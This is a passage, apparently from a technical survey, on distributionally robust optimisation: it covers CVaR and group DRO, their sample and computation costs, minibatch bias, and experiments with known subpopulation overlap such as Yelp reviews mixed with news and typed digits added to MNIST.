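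Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same 784 parameters. They also proved that very wide neural networks trained with squared loss give nearly the same predictions under reweighting as under ERM. For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the widest-margin classifier regardless of how the examples are weighted.

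The result is less complete for CVaR, because the proof that training loss will reach zero assumes that every example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR with α below 1 gives some examples zero weight at each step. If a linear model's training loss does reach zero under CVaR, the final model is still the same as ERM's.

A weak penalty on the parameters does not help. Zhai and colleagues show that for very wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss can still fall below ε, the predictions differ from ERM's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Regularisation must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the example weights matter, which agrees with the experiments on group DRO.

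The proofs assume that training continues to the end. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why stopping sooner matters. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified model of such a network, the weights change the order of learning but not the final result. Their weights were fixed in advance for each class, so this is only indirect evidence about DRO.

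### Pretrained models

Most current work starts from a network already trained on a large dataset, and such networks can also overfit small groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models until they had almost no training loss. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, giving more weight to the rarer class helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed and was no better than without the extra weight. They think the models had overfitted the smallest group in the rarer class, such as blond men in CelebA. Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes.

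Part of the problem lies in the last layer, which combines the features that the rest of the network has learned. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that ERM often learns useful features even when its predictions rely on misleading ones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ERM with group DRO in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining only the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. ERM's features were therefore just as good, and most of group DRO's advantage came from how it combined them.

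A last layer has far fewer parameters than a whole network and often cannot fit all its training data, so weights can still affect it. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the best weight for a two-class problem with normally distributed features and squared loss. If the rare class has a share π of the data and there are δ parameters per example, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

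$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual correction for unequal class sizes. With π = 0.2, the weight is 4 when there are very few parameters and rises to 7 when there is one parameter for every five examples. At δ = 0.4 or more, no finite weight equalises the errors.

Recent results for group DRO are consistent with this account. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 41.6% to 75.7% on CelebA, and from 51.0% to 65.4% on Waterbirds. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, which may make it harder for a last layer to fit them all. The group weights would then have a larger effect.

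## What does a small overlap parameter cost in data and computation?

Even when a lower α would lead to a better model, that model is harder to find. The worst-case loss depends on only a share α of the data, so a small α leaves few examples to learn from. Most of the training computation also goes to examples that have no effect on the result.

### The effective sample size

With $n$ training examples, the worst-case distribution usually puts a weight of $1/(\alpha n)$ on each of $\alpha n$ examples and ignores the rest. The effective sample size, defined as $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$ that total 1, is then $\alpha n$, so at $\alpha = 0.01$ a dataset of 10,000 examples has an effective sample size of 100. Reweighting that keeps every example reduces the effective sample size less. For example, raising a group's share from 10% to 50% leaves about 3,600 out of 10,000.

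The effective sample size also equals $n$ divided by the average of the squared density ratio, $L^2$. The smallest chi-squared ball that contains the α set limits this average to at most 1/α, so the ball contains exactly the reweightings whose effective sample size is at least αn.

The full cost is somewhat higher, because the data must also show where the worst share begins. In a large sample, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is approximately

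$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses within the worst share α and $m$ is the amount by which their average exceeds the threshold η. The $\sigma^2$ term is the usual error from averaging αn random examples. The $m^2$ term arises because the number of examples above the true threshold varies from sample to sample. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a sample of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.01 for the average loss, 0.04 for the CVaR at α = 0.1 and 0.14 at α = 0.01. Reducing the last figure to 0.01 would take about 2 million examples.

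This formula applies to one fixed model. Training chooses among many, and it can select one that happens to do well on the few examples that count. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, bound the largest gap between estimated and true CVaR over a finite set of $H$ models. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2H/\delta)}{n}}$$

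with probability at least 1 − δ. Guarantees of this kind can be very weak. With a single model, 10,000 examples, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.92, which is more than the largest possible loss. Their proof contains a tighter bound for the more dangerous error, an estimate that is too low. In the same case, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by at most 0.49.

In the well-specified regressions discussed earlier, α has no effect on the ideal model, so DRO and ERM have the same target coefficients. Duchi and Namkoong note that DRO may still estimate them less precisely.

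### Why rare losses are hard to estimate

Suppose that one example in 10,000 has a large loss $M$ and all others have a loss of zero. A random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no high-loss example. Every loss in such a sample is zero, so no method can use it to distinguish this population from one in which high losses never occur.

This hardly affects the average loss, because the rare event contributes only $M/10{,}000$ to it. But the worst-case distribution can make the event much more common. CVaR at α = 0.1 can raise its share to 0.1%, and a divergence ball can raise it much further.

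Duchi and Namkoong use rare two-valued losses of this kind to prove how fast any method can learn. They consider Cressie-Read balls with a fixed radius and measure the error as the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable. In the least favourable cases, this error shrinks no faster than

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Minimising the worst-case loss on the sample matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent arises because a sample of size $n$ can easily miss an event with probability $1/n$, while the worst-case distribution can raise that probability to roughly $n^{-1/k_*}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the radius.

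The last column below uses the smallest ball that contains the α set at α = 0.1.

| Uncertainty set | $k_*$ | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error | Highest share of a 1-in-10,000 event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared ball, k = 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 3% |
| Ball with k = 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 8% |
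| Ball with k = 1.25 | 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much | 15% |

Changing α alone changes the constant in front but not the exponent. For the smallest ball that contains the α set, one of Duchi and Namkoong's lower bounds on the error in estimating the worst-case loss is proportional to $M\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(\alpha n)}$, so the effective sample size αn limits every estimator. This bound applies to the least favourable problems, and typical ones can be easier. If the worst-case loss is smooth enough in the parameters, their estimation error eventually shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for every ball in the table.

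### Estimating the loss when only the inputs shift

The marginal set, in which only the inputs can shift, requires an estimate of the expected loss at each input. If $m$ people label each of $n$ inputs, one can average the losses for each input and take the CVaR of the averages. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

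$$C\,\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{\min(m,n)}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Dividing α by 10 therefore multiplies the labels and inputs needed for the same guarantee by 100.

The smaller of $m$ and $n$ determines the bound because adding inputs does not remove the noise in each input's average. CVaR selects the inputs with the highest averages, including some that are high because of label noise. With one label per input, the estimate is the joint CVaR. The word-similarity data have 13 ratings per pair, so adding pairs would not improve this guarantee.

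Without repeated labels, the method has to use data from similar inputs, which become scarce as the number of input features, $d$, grows. The guaranteed rate falls to $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$, where $p$ is a setting between 1 and 2. Values near 1 approximate the CVaR more closely but make estimation harder. Even at $p = 2$, halving the error with ten features would take 2,048 times as much data.

Duchi and colleagues argue that this rate is too pessimistic in practice. The method's estimate still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss when a margin is added, and that margin shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ regardless of the number of features. In simulations based on the regression example with a 15% minority, they measured the loss on the worst 5% of inputs. With one or ten features, the marginal method did substantially better than ERM and joint DRO from about 500 examples. With 50 features, it clearly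 beat both only above about 1,000 examples.

### What a minibatch misses

Large models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small random batch of examples. The average loss on a batch is correct on average, but the CVaR on a batch is too low on average. The reason is that each batch sets its own threshold. If $F_B(\eta)$ is the dual formula for CVaR computed on batch $B$, then

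$$\mathbb{E}_B\Big[\inf_\eta F_B(\eta)\Big]\;\le\;\inf_\eta\,\mathbb{E}_B\big[F_B(\eta)\big]=\text{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

On any batch, the batch's own best threshold gives a value no higher than the population's best threshold does. Averaged over batches, the value from the population's threshold equals the population CVaR, so the average value from the batch thresholds is at most the population CVaR and usually below it.

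At α = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains an average of 0.64 examples from the worst 1%, and 53% of batches contain none. If the worst 1% of examples have a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0, the true CVaR is 1, but the average CVaR over batches of 64 is 0.47. This average rises to 0.83 with batches of 500 and 0.94 with batches of 5,000.

Small batches also limit the effect of lowering α. When α is at most 1/64, the CVaR of a batch of 64 is its largest loss, so lowering α from 0.015 to 0.001 would not change training.

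Levy and colleagues prove that the bias of a batch of size $n$ is at most of order $B\min\{1,(\alpha n)^{-1/2}\}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. Two-valued losses like those in the example reach this order. If the losses are spread smoothly around the threshold, the bias falls faster, as $1/n$. The variance of the gradient is at most of order $G^2/(\alpha n)$, where $G$ bounds the norm of each example's gradient. The first bias bound and the variance bound both depend on the batch size only through $\alpha n$.

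Training η along with the model removes this bias, because the dual formula at a fixed η is an ordinary average. But only losses above η count, so at α = 0.01 most batches of 64 would give the model either no gradients or one or two at 100 times their normal size.

### How much computation is enough

Levy and colleagues compare methods by how many gradients each needs to compute to get within ε of the lowest possible CVaR. Their theory covers convex losses with bounded gradients. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

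| Method | Gradients needed | Relative to ERM at α = 0.01 with a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with stochastic gradients | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| Levy and colleagues' methods for CVaR | $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| Dual form with η as a parameter | $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 10,000 |
| All $N$ examples at every step | $N/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |

They also prove that no method that learns by sampling examples can improve on $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, their method needs about $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ gradients, but the known lower bound is $\rho/\varepsilon^2$, so a faster method may exist.

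Plain minibatches reach the CVaR rate only under extra conditions on the losses. To reach it without those conditions, Levy and colleagues use multilevel Monte Carlo, which usually draws a small batch but occasionally draws a much larger one. The algorithm computes the gradient on a small part of the batch and adds a correction, which is the gradient on the whole batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, divided by the probability of drawing a batch of that size. On average, the corrections add up to the difference between the small-batch gradient and the gradient on the largest possible batch. The estimate therefore has the same bias as one from the largest batch, but the average number of examples it uses grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size.

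Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. Plain minibatches worked better than multilevel Monte Carlo, which converged more slowly because its gradients were noisier. The minibatch bias was already small at sizes just above 10, except with the chi-squared ball on the digits. The CVaR estimates were as biased as the theory predicts, but minimising the biased objective led to nearly the same model.

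Batches of 50 to 5,000 examples came within 2% of the optimum with 27 to 36 times less work than full batches on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times less on the digits. For a version of chi-squared DRO that penalises the divergence instead of limiting it, ImageNet training took 380 minutes with full batches and 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000. Batches of 10 took 850 minutes, partly because they used parallel hardware poorly.

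On the digits, DRO reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, with little effect on the average. On ImageNet, it reduced the log loss on the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about 4 points, but the average loss rose by up to 10% and average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

### Training against the worst topics

Topic CVaR needs a different algorithm, because its dual formula applies the threshold to a topic's average loss, which a minibatch provides only approximately. Applying the threshold to individual sentences instead would turn the objective back into ordinary CVaR. Oren and colleagues therefore treat training as a game in which one player chooses the mixture of topics and the other updates the language model. Each round has four steps:

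1. Draw a batch of sentences and compute their baselined losses.
2. Update a running average of the loss for each topic, and a running estimate of its share of the corpus.
3. Find the worst-case mixture from these running estimates, filling it with the highest-loss topics first, as before.
4. Update the model, multiplying each sentence's gradient by its topic's share of this mixture divided by its share of the corpus.

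In the earlier example with three topics, the worst-case mixture at α = 0.2 changes the shares of topics A, B and C from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The algorithm multiplies the gradients of sentences from topic A by 2.5 and those from topic C by 5, and ignores sentences from topic B. In general, every multiplier is either 1/α or 0, with at most one exception.

These multipliers can change abruptly. If training lowers the loss on topic C from 60 to 39, topic A, with a loss of 40, becomes the worst topic and makes up the whole mixture. Its multiplier rises to 5, and topic C's drops from 5 to 0. The model then stops learning from topic C until topic C's running loss exceeds topic A's again. A smaller α makes these jumps larger, and outliers can make training even less stable.

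Oren and colleagues made three changes to stabilise training. They replaced the plain running averages with exponentially weighted ones, which gradually discount losses from earlier, worse versions of the model. They set a minimum multiplier of 0.1 so that no topic disappeared from training. They never trained with α below 0.2, even when the true overlap was smaller. With these changes, the models reliably converged to similar validation losses.

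The floor on α weakens the protection for small subpopulations. At α = 0.2, a topic with 10% of the corpus can make up at most half of the worst-case mixture, so the CVaR guarantee does not cover a test population consisting only of that topic.

### Sampling hard examples more often

Large multipliers are unnecessary if the algorithm draws hard examples more often and gives each one an ordinary update. Curi and colleagues do this in Ada-CVaR, another game between two players. A sampler keeps a weight for every training example, and all the weights start equal. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

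1. The sampler draws an example, with higher probability for those with larger weights.
2. The learner makes a normal gradient update on that example.
3. The sampler divides the example's new loss by the probability with which it drew the example, and increases the weight exponentially with the result.

The division in the third step compensates for examples that the sampler rarely draws. Training starts as ordinary ERM and gradually shifts towards high-loss examples.

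The hard part is keeping every example's probability within the CVaR cap of $1/(\alpha N)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Curi and colleagues consider all sets of $k = \alpha N$ examples and make the probability of each set proportional to the product of the weights of its examples. An example's chance of being in the chosen set is at most 1, so dividing that chance by $k$ gives a probability of at most $1/k$, which equals the cap. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, there are about $6\times10^{139}$ such sets, but the algorithm avoids listing them by using a close approximation to compute each example's probability directly. Drawing an example then takes time proportional to $\log N$.

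After $T$ steps, the expected CVaR on the training data exceeds its minimum by at most order $\sqrt{N\log N/T}$, plus any error in the learner's optimisation. This bound does not depend on α, but making it small requires many passes through a large dataset. Levy and colleagues point out that in the worst case the method is about as slow as using all the examples at every step.

Ada-CVaR was much faster than this in practice. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85% training accuracy in 7 passes through the data, while ERM took 9. The dual form with minibatches, which Curi and colleagues call truncated CVaR, never exceeded 70%. They had to train it at a much lower learning rate to prevent numerical overflow.

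To test protection against a shift, they took eight two-class datasets and removed examples of the more common class until it made up 10% of the training data. They left the test data unchanged, so the rarer class in training was the more common one in testing. They set α to 0.1, which covers any test mixture of the two classes. The table shows the test accuracy of linear classifiers, averaged over five random splits.

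| Dataset | ERM | Truncated CVaR | Ada-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 60% | 61% | 65% |
| Australian | 46% | 46% | 68% |
| German | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Monks | 40% | 39% | 49% |
| Phoneme | 55% | 52% | 58% |
| Spambase | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Splice | 50% | 77% | 84% |
| Titanic | 41% | 50% | 46% |

Mean accuracy over the eight datasets was 51% for ERM, 55% for truncated CVaR and 62% for Ada-CVaR. ERM's results varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of about 30 points on Splice. On German, Monks and Titanic, Ada-CVaR scored below 50%, so always predicting the more common test class would have done better. Repeating examples of the rarer class until the training data were balanced raised the mean to 57% for ERM and 68% for Ada-CVaR, but this depends on knowing which way the class proportions will change.

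Ada-CVaR's higher accuracy does not come from minimising CVaR more completely. On Adult without any shift, truncated CVaR had a test CVaR of 0.70, against 1.95 for Ada-CVaR and 3.13 for ERM. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69 on every example, so truncated CVaR had come close to the uninformative prediction expected from the critical share. Its accuracy was 71%, against 85% for the other two methods. Curi and colleagues suggest that Ada-CVaR benefits from the changing mixture of examples during training, which may prepare it better for shifts less extreme than the worst case.

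They also varied the class proportions in CIFAR-10 while keeping α at 0.1. Ada-CVaR had the highest test accuracy at every degree of shift with two networks. Its advantage over ERM was much smaller with ResNet-18, possibly because that network can fit all its training examples, which makes α irrelevant.

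## What do experiments with a known overlap show?

For most real datasets, nobody knows the true overlap α*, the share of the training distribution that the test population makes up. Several researchers have therefore built training sets from two sources in chosen proportions and tested their models on the smaller source alone. This let them compare the α used in training with the true value and measure how much a wrong choice hurts performance.

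### Restaurant reviews diluted with news

Oren and colleagues started with 500,000 sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews and added newswire sentences until the reviews made up a share α* of the total. This took 500,000 newswire sentences at α* = 0.5 and 4.5 million at α* = 0.1. The number of review sentences stayed the same, so the experiment separates the effect of dilution from the effect of having few examples. The test set contained only new Yelp sentences.

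The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. A perplexity of 32 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 32 equally likely words. Perplexity depends on the vocabulary. All the models in this study used the same one, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with those from other studies.

ERM's perplexity on reviews was 32 when it was trained on reviews alone and 43 at α* = 0.1. At α* = 0.7, it did slightly better than it had without any news, but its perplexity rose steeply once α* fell below 0.4. Stopping training when performance on held-out Yelp sentences was best helped very little.

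Topic CVaR, which caps the weight of each topic and uses the baselined loss, lowered perplexity at α* = 0.1 by 5.5 points, half of what ERM had lost. An oracle version, which was given the true source of each sentence (Yelp or the newswire), did only slightly better, so imperfect topics explain little of the remaining drop in performance.

Some of the damage probably came from the limits of the models. A perfect model of the 10% mixture would give every review sentence at least a tenth of the probability that a perfect model of reviews gives it, which adds at most 3.3 bits to the loss on the whole sentence. The rise from 32 to 43 is about 0.43 bits per word, which exceeds 3.3 bits for any sentence of eight words or more. All the models also trained for the same number of steps, so ERM trained on only a tenth as many review sentences at α* = 0.1 as it did on pure Yelp data. A larger model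 or longer training might have narrowed the gap.

These were small Transformers from 2019, so the perplexities are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since applied related methods to larger problems. According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DoReMi (2023) runs group DRO on a small model to choose the data mixture for pretraining a language model, and later work used group DRO to align models with the preferences of different groups of people.

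Oren and colleagues also tested the same models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Hotel and restaurant reviewers both discuss service, but hotel reviewers write more about rooms and locations. Strictly, this is not a subpopulation shift, so the CVaR guarantee does not cover it. Topic CVaR still lowered perplexity by 4 points, so most of the benefit carried over to a similar population.

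The published perplexities are for reviews only, so they do not show how much the protection reduced performance on news. But in a comparison of individual sentences at α* = 0.1, ERM did better on common newswire sentences and on reviews that resemble news, such as one about an accident that ended in a "fire and rescue ride". Topic CVaR did better on typical reviews, such as those praising the size of the servings.

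### The cost of a wrong α

The main comparison used α = α* wherever possible. At α* = 1, this makes topic CVaR the same as ERM, so the two performed equally well there. The runs in which α did not match the mixture are more informative.

Oren and colleagues found that a poorly chosen α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, depending on α*. When they trained on reviews alone, so that there was no shift, perplexity was about 2 points higher with α = 0.2 than with ERM. At α* = 0.1, every value of α they tried did better than ERM, and perplexity rose roughly in proportion to the distance between α and α*. In these mixtures, a moderately wrong α was therefore less harmful than ignoring a large shift.

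Oren and colleagues kept α at 0.2 for every α* below 0.2, so the 5.5-point gain at α* = 0.1 comes from a run with α at twice the true overlap. The main comparison does not show whether setting α to 0.1, the true overlap, would have recovered more of the loss or made training fail.

The result also depends on the choice of units. Models trained against arbitrary sets of sentences had the perplexities above 80 mentioned earlier at every α*, including α* = 1. A wrong α raises perplexity by 2 or 3 points, which is small compared with the increase from a badly designed set.

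### Typed digits among handwritten ones

Duchi and Namkoong took MNIST, a standard training set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and replaced between 0 and 600 images of each digit with typed ones in various fonts. The typed images, which were the minority group, therefore made up 0% to 10% of the set. Because the total number of images stayed the same, a smaller share also meant fewer minority examples, unlike in the Yelp experiment.

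The features came from LeNet, a small image network trained on the same mixture. DRO and ERM trained only a linear classifier on these features. A limit on the size of its parameters can keep the classifier from fitting every training example.

DRO used a chi-squared ball, with radii up to ρ = 50. By the conversion derived earlier, a ball of radius 50 contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 1/(1 + 2 × 50), or about 1%. The table gives pairs of error rates on typed digits, with ERM first and DRO at ρ = 50 second.

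| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 | Digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4%, 16.8% | 30.1%, 26.0% | 35.6%, 38.4% | 6.7%, 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 12.1%, 10.4% | 22.0%, 17.0% | 21.1%, 14.3% | 6.9%, 7.0% |
| 0.17% | 11.1%, 9.5% | 19.0%, 10.8% | 19.7%, 12.8% | 6.9%, 7.2% |
| 1% | 6.0%, 5.2% | 10.7%, 5.8% | 8.0%, 8.0% | 4.9%, 3.5% |
| 1.67% | 5.1%, 3.8% | 9.4%, 4.1% | 6.6%, 5.9% | 4.6%, 3.5% |
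| 10% | 2.1%, 0.6% | 3.4%, 0.6% | 1.8%, 0.4% | 2.7%, 0.7% |

DRO made fewer errors on typed digits overall at every share of typed images tested. The gains were largest on difficult digits, reaching 8.2 points on digit 9 when typed images made up 0.17% of the data. On handwritten digits, the error rate stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points.

DRO did the clearest harm in the first row, where it raised the error on digit 6 by 2.8 points. There were no typed images in training, so the true overlap is zero. DRO can still change the classifier, but nothing ensures that the change will help. DRO was also slightly worse than ERM on digit 3, which was easy for ERM, at shares of 0.1% and 0.17%.

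The guarantee for ρ = 50 covers the typed digits as a whole only when they make up at least 1% of the data. It covers typed 9s alone only in the last row, where they make up 1% of the data, so many of the gains on digit 9 occurred outside the guarantee. A subpopulation that is too small to fill the worst-case distribution can still receive much more weight than in ERM.

The effect on average performance depends on the size of the minority. When typed digits make up 10% of the training mixture, the gain on them offsets nearly all of the loss on handwritten digits, so the average error over the mixture rises by at most 0.03 points and may fall. At 1%, the average error can rise by up to 0.19 points, because there are too few typed digits to offset even a small loss on the rest.

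Adding minority data helped more than using DRO. ERM with 100 typed images per digit had an error rate of 5.1%, slightly below the 5.2% of DRO with 60. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the overall gain was modest because the typed test set is not the worst case that DRO optimises for. A ball with ρ = 50 also contains many other populations, such as the hardest handwritten digits.

When Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 typed digits, DRO improved accuracy on the worst subgroup only slightly, despite the large reduction in log loss reported earlier. In their digit and ImageNet experiments, the benefits appeared mainly in continuous measures such as log loss, so error rates alone would have missed most of the improvement on the digits.

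### A simulated shift with an exact overlap

Duchi and Namkoong also simulated a two-class problem with five input features, in which a plane through the origin separates the classes. They flipped a random 10% of the labels. For testing, they rotated the plane, so inputs between its old and new positions usually had the opposite label from the one they would have had in training.

Reweighting can reproduce the new relation between inputs and labels only because the random label errors already put some examples of it in the training data. For inputs between the two planes, the label that becomes correct has a probability of 0.1 in training and 0.9 in testing. The largest density ratio is therefore 9, and the true overlap is 1/9 for every rotation.

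The angle still affects the chi-squared divergence, because a larger rotation changes the labels of more inputs. A rotation of $s$ radians changes the labels of a share $s/\pi$ of the inputs, and the divergence is about $3.6\,s/\pi$. The experiment used a radius of 0.5, so the chi-squared ball contains rotations of up to about 25 degrees.

With 100 training examples, ERM had the lowest average loss when there was no rotation, but the order of the methods reversed as the angle grew. Under large rotations, the best method was the most robust one, a Cressie-Read ball with k = 1.5, which can give rare examples more weight than the chi-squared ball can. In this experiment, the random label errors that usually worsen DRO's results happened to resemble the test population.

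In another simulation, 10% of 1,000 training examples followed a different linear relation from the rest. ERM had the best average loss and the worst loss on the minority. An estimator given the group labels had the opposite pattern. DRO fell between them, and its position depended on ρ and k. Compared with ERM, DRO reduced the minority loss by more than it raised the average loss.

### Dog breeds and crime rates

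The trade-off did not appear in every experiment. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise 120 breeds of dog, using 100 photographs of each. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the five highest-scoring ones. Accuracy on each method's worst breed was 3% with ERM and 17% with DRO. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% with ERM to 38% with DRO.

This is consistent with the rule that ERM has the lowest average loss, because that rule applies to the training loss with unlimited data, whereas the study measured the accuracy of a combined classifier on new photographs. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that DRO acted as a form of regularisation, which can improve predictions even without a shift.

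DRO may also have helped by partly correcting a class imbalance. Duchi and Namkoong trained a separate classifier for each breed against all the others, so each breed made up only 0.83% of its classifier's training data. At ρ = 10, the worst-case distribution can raise that share to about 41%. Accuracy on the breeds that were hardest for ERM improved until ρ reached 10 and then declined, which they attribute to excessive caution.

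A study of crime rates in American communities showed the more familiar trade-off between worst-case and typical error. The task was to predict violent crime per person from 122 characteristics of a community, using 1,800 examples for training and 318 for testing. The data had no known minority group, so the study compared the median error with the largest errors. As ρ rose from 0.001 to 10, the largest error fell and the median error slowly increased. Standard penalties on the parameters did not have this effect. Compared with models trained using those penalties, DRO had a similar or slightly higher median error but much smaller largest errors.

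### Wrong values of α when only the inputs shift

Duchi and colleagues tested a wrong α in the earlier regression example, where a 15% minority follows a downward trend and the noisy majority an upward one. They trained with α = 0.3, twice the minority's share, and measured the loss on the worst part of the population, varying the size of that part. At every size, their marginal method, which protects only against shifts in the inputs, had a loss at most 1.2 times that of an oracle trained to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. ERM and joint DRO did much worse on the smallest parts.

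This seems to show that α can be twice the right value without much harm, but the actual method protects smaller groups than its nominal α suggests. In place of the average excess loss in the CVaR formula, it uses

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(R(X)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $R(X)$ is the expected loss for an input. The dual form of a chi-squared ball is the same, except that it has $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ in place of 1/α. Matching the two gives $1+2\rho = 1/\alpha^2$, so the smallest subpopulation that the ball is sure to contain has a share of

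$$\frac{1}{1+2\rho} = \alpha^2.$$

At α = 0.3 this is 9%, below the minority's 15%, so the "wrong" value was still low enough to protect the minority.

The same calculation may explain the results of a second test, in which models were trained at α = 0.15 and evaluated on the worst 5% of inputs. A version of the method that approximates ordinary CVaR did well on the worst 15% but poorly on the worst 5%. The version with squared losses did reasonably well on both. Its nominal α of 0.15 corresponds to a protected share of about 2%, so its uncertainty set included the worst 5%.

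Two experiments on real data also used a nominal α that differed from the test population's share. In the first, models predicted people's similarity ratings for pairs of words. All methods were trained at α = 0.3 and had a low average error, but on about the worst 5% of word pairs, ERM's predictions were close to random. Joint DRO cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and the marginal method reduced it further.

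In the second experiment, the models learned to predict quality ratings for red wines from their chemical properties, then predicted ratings for white wines. White wines are not a subpopulation of the red wine data, so no value of α gives a guarantee here. The marginal method, at α = 0.15, still had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO on the white wines as a whole and on their worst subsets. This held for smoothness settings from 0.1 to 300.

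Joint DRO did far worse on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Duchi and colleagues trained at α = 0.4, then split the test data into two groups by each of seven attributes, such as sex and age. They recorded the error rate on the worse group, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data. The last three columns give the change from ERM in percentage points.

| Attribute used for the split | ERM error | Joint CVaR | Joint DRO with squared losses | Marginal DRO |
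|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | +9.6 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | +9.2 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6% | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.8 |

The marginal method reduced the worst-group error in six of the seven splits, but only by 1 to 3 points, with margins of error of about 1 point. It did not help with the split that had the highest error, between young people and everyone else.

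The critical share can explain joint DRO's poor results. With two labels, it is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, so it exceeds 0.4 if even the best classifier is wrong about more than 20% of people. ERM's error rates make this likely. In that case, α = 0.4 looks cautious but is too low for the data, and joint DRO favours giving both outcomes a probability of one half for everyone. Its error rates of 43% to 49% on most splits are consistent with a model that has moved towards such predictions.

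### Outliers, scarce data and less distinct groups

A mixture of two clean sources leaves out common problems such as outliers, which Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) included in a simulation in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*. Their models predict which people will experience an event, such as death, sooner than others. In the training data, 90% came from a majority group, 8% came from a minority in which one risk factor had the opposite effect, and 2% were outliers. The test data had no outliers, and the minority's share rose to 20%, which is 2.5 times its share in training, so the true overlap was 0.4.

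They trained with α = 0.1. At this value, the 2% of outliers could make up a fifth of the worst-case distribution if the loss were an ordinary average over people. Their loss compares people with one another, so this figure is only a guide. Performance fluctuated widely during training, as it did for an existing chi-squared method.

Kim and colleagues then let the method reduce the influence of up to 5% of the training data before it searched for the worst tenth, which stabilised training. The worst-group C-index reached about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the standard model. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of people that a model ranks in the right order, and chance is 0.5. Both runs used the same α, so knowing the minority's share would not have been enough to make α = 0.1 work.

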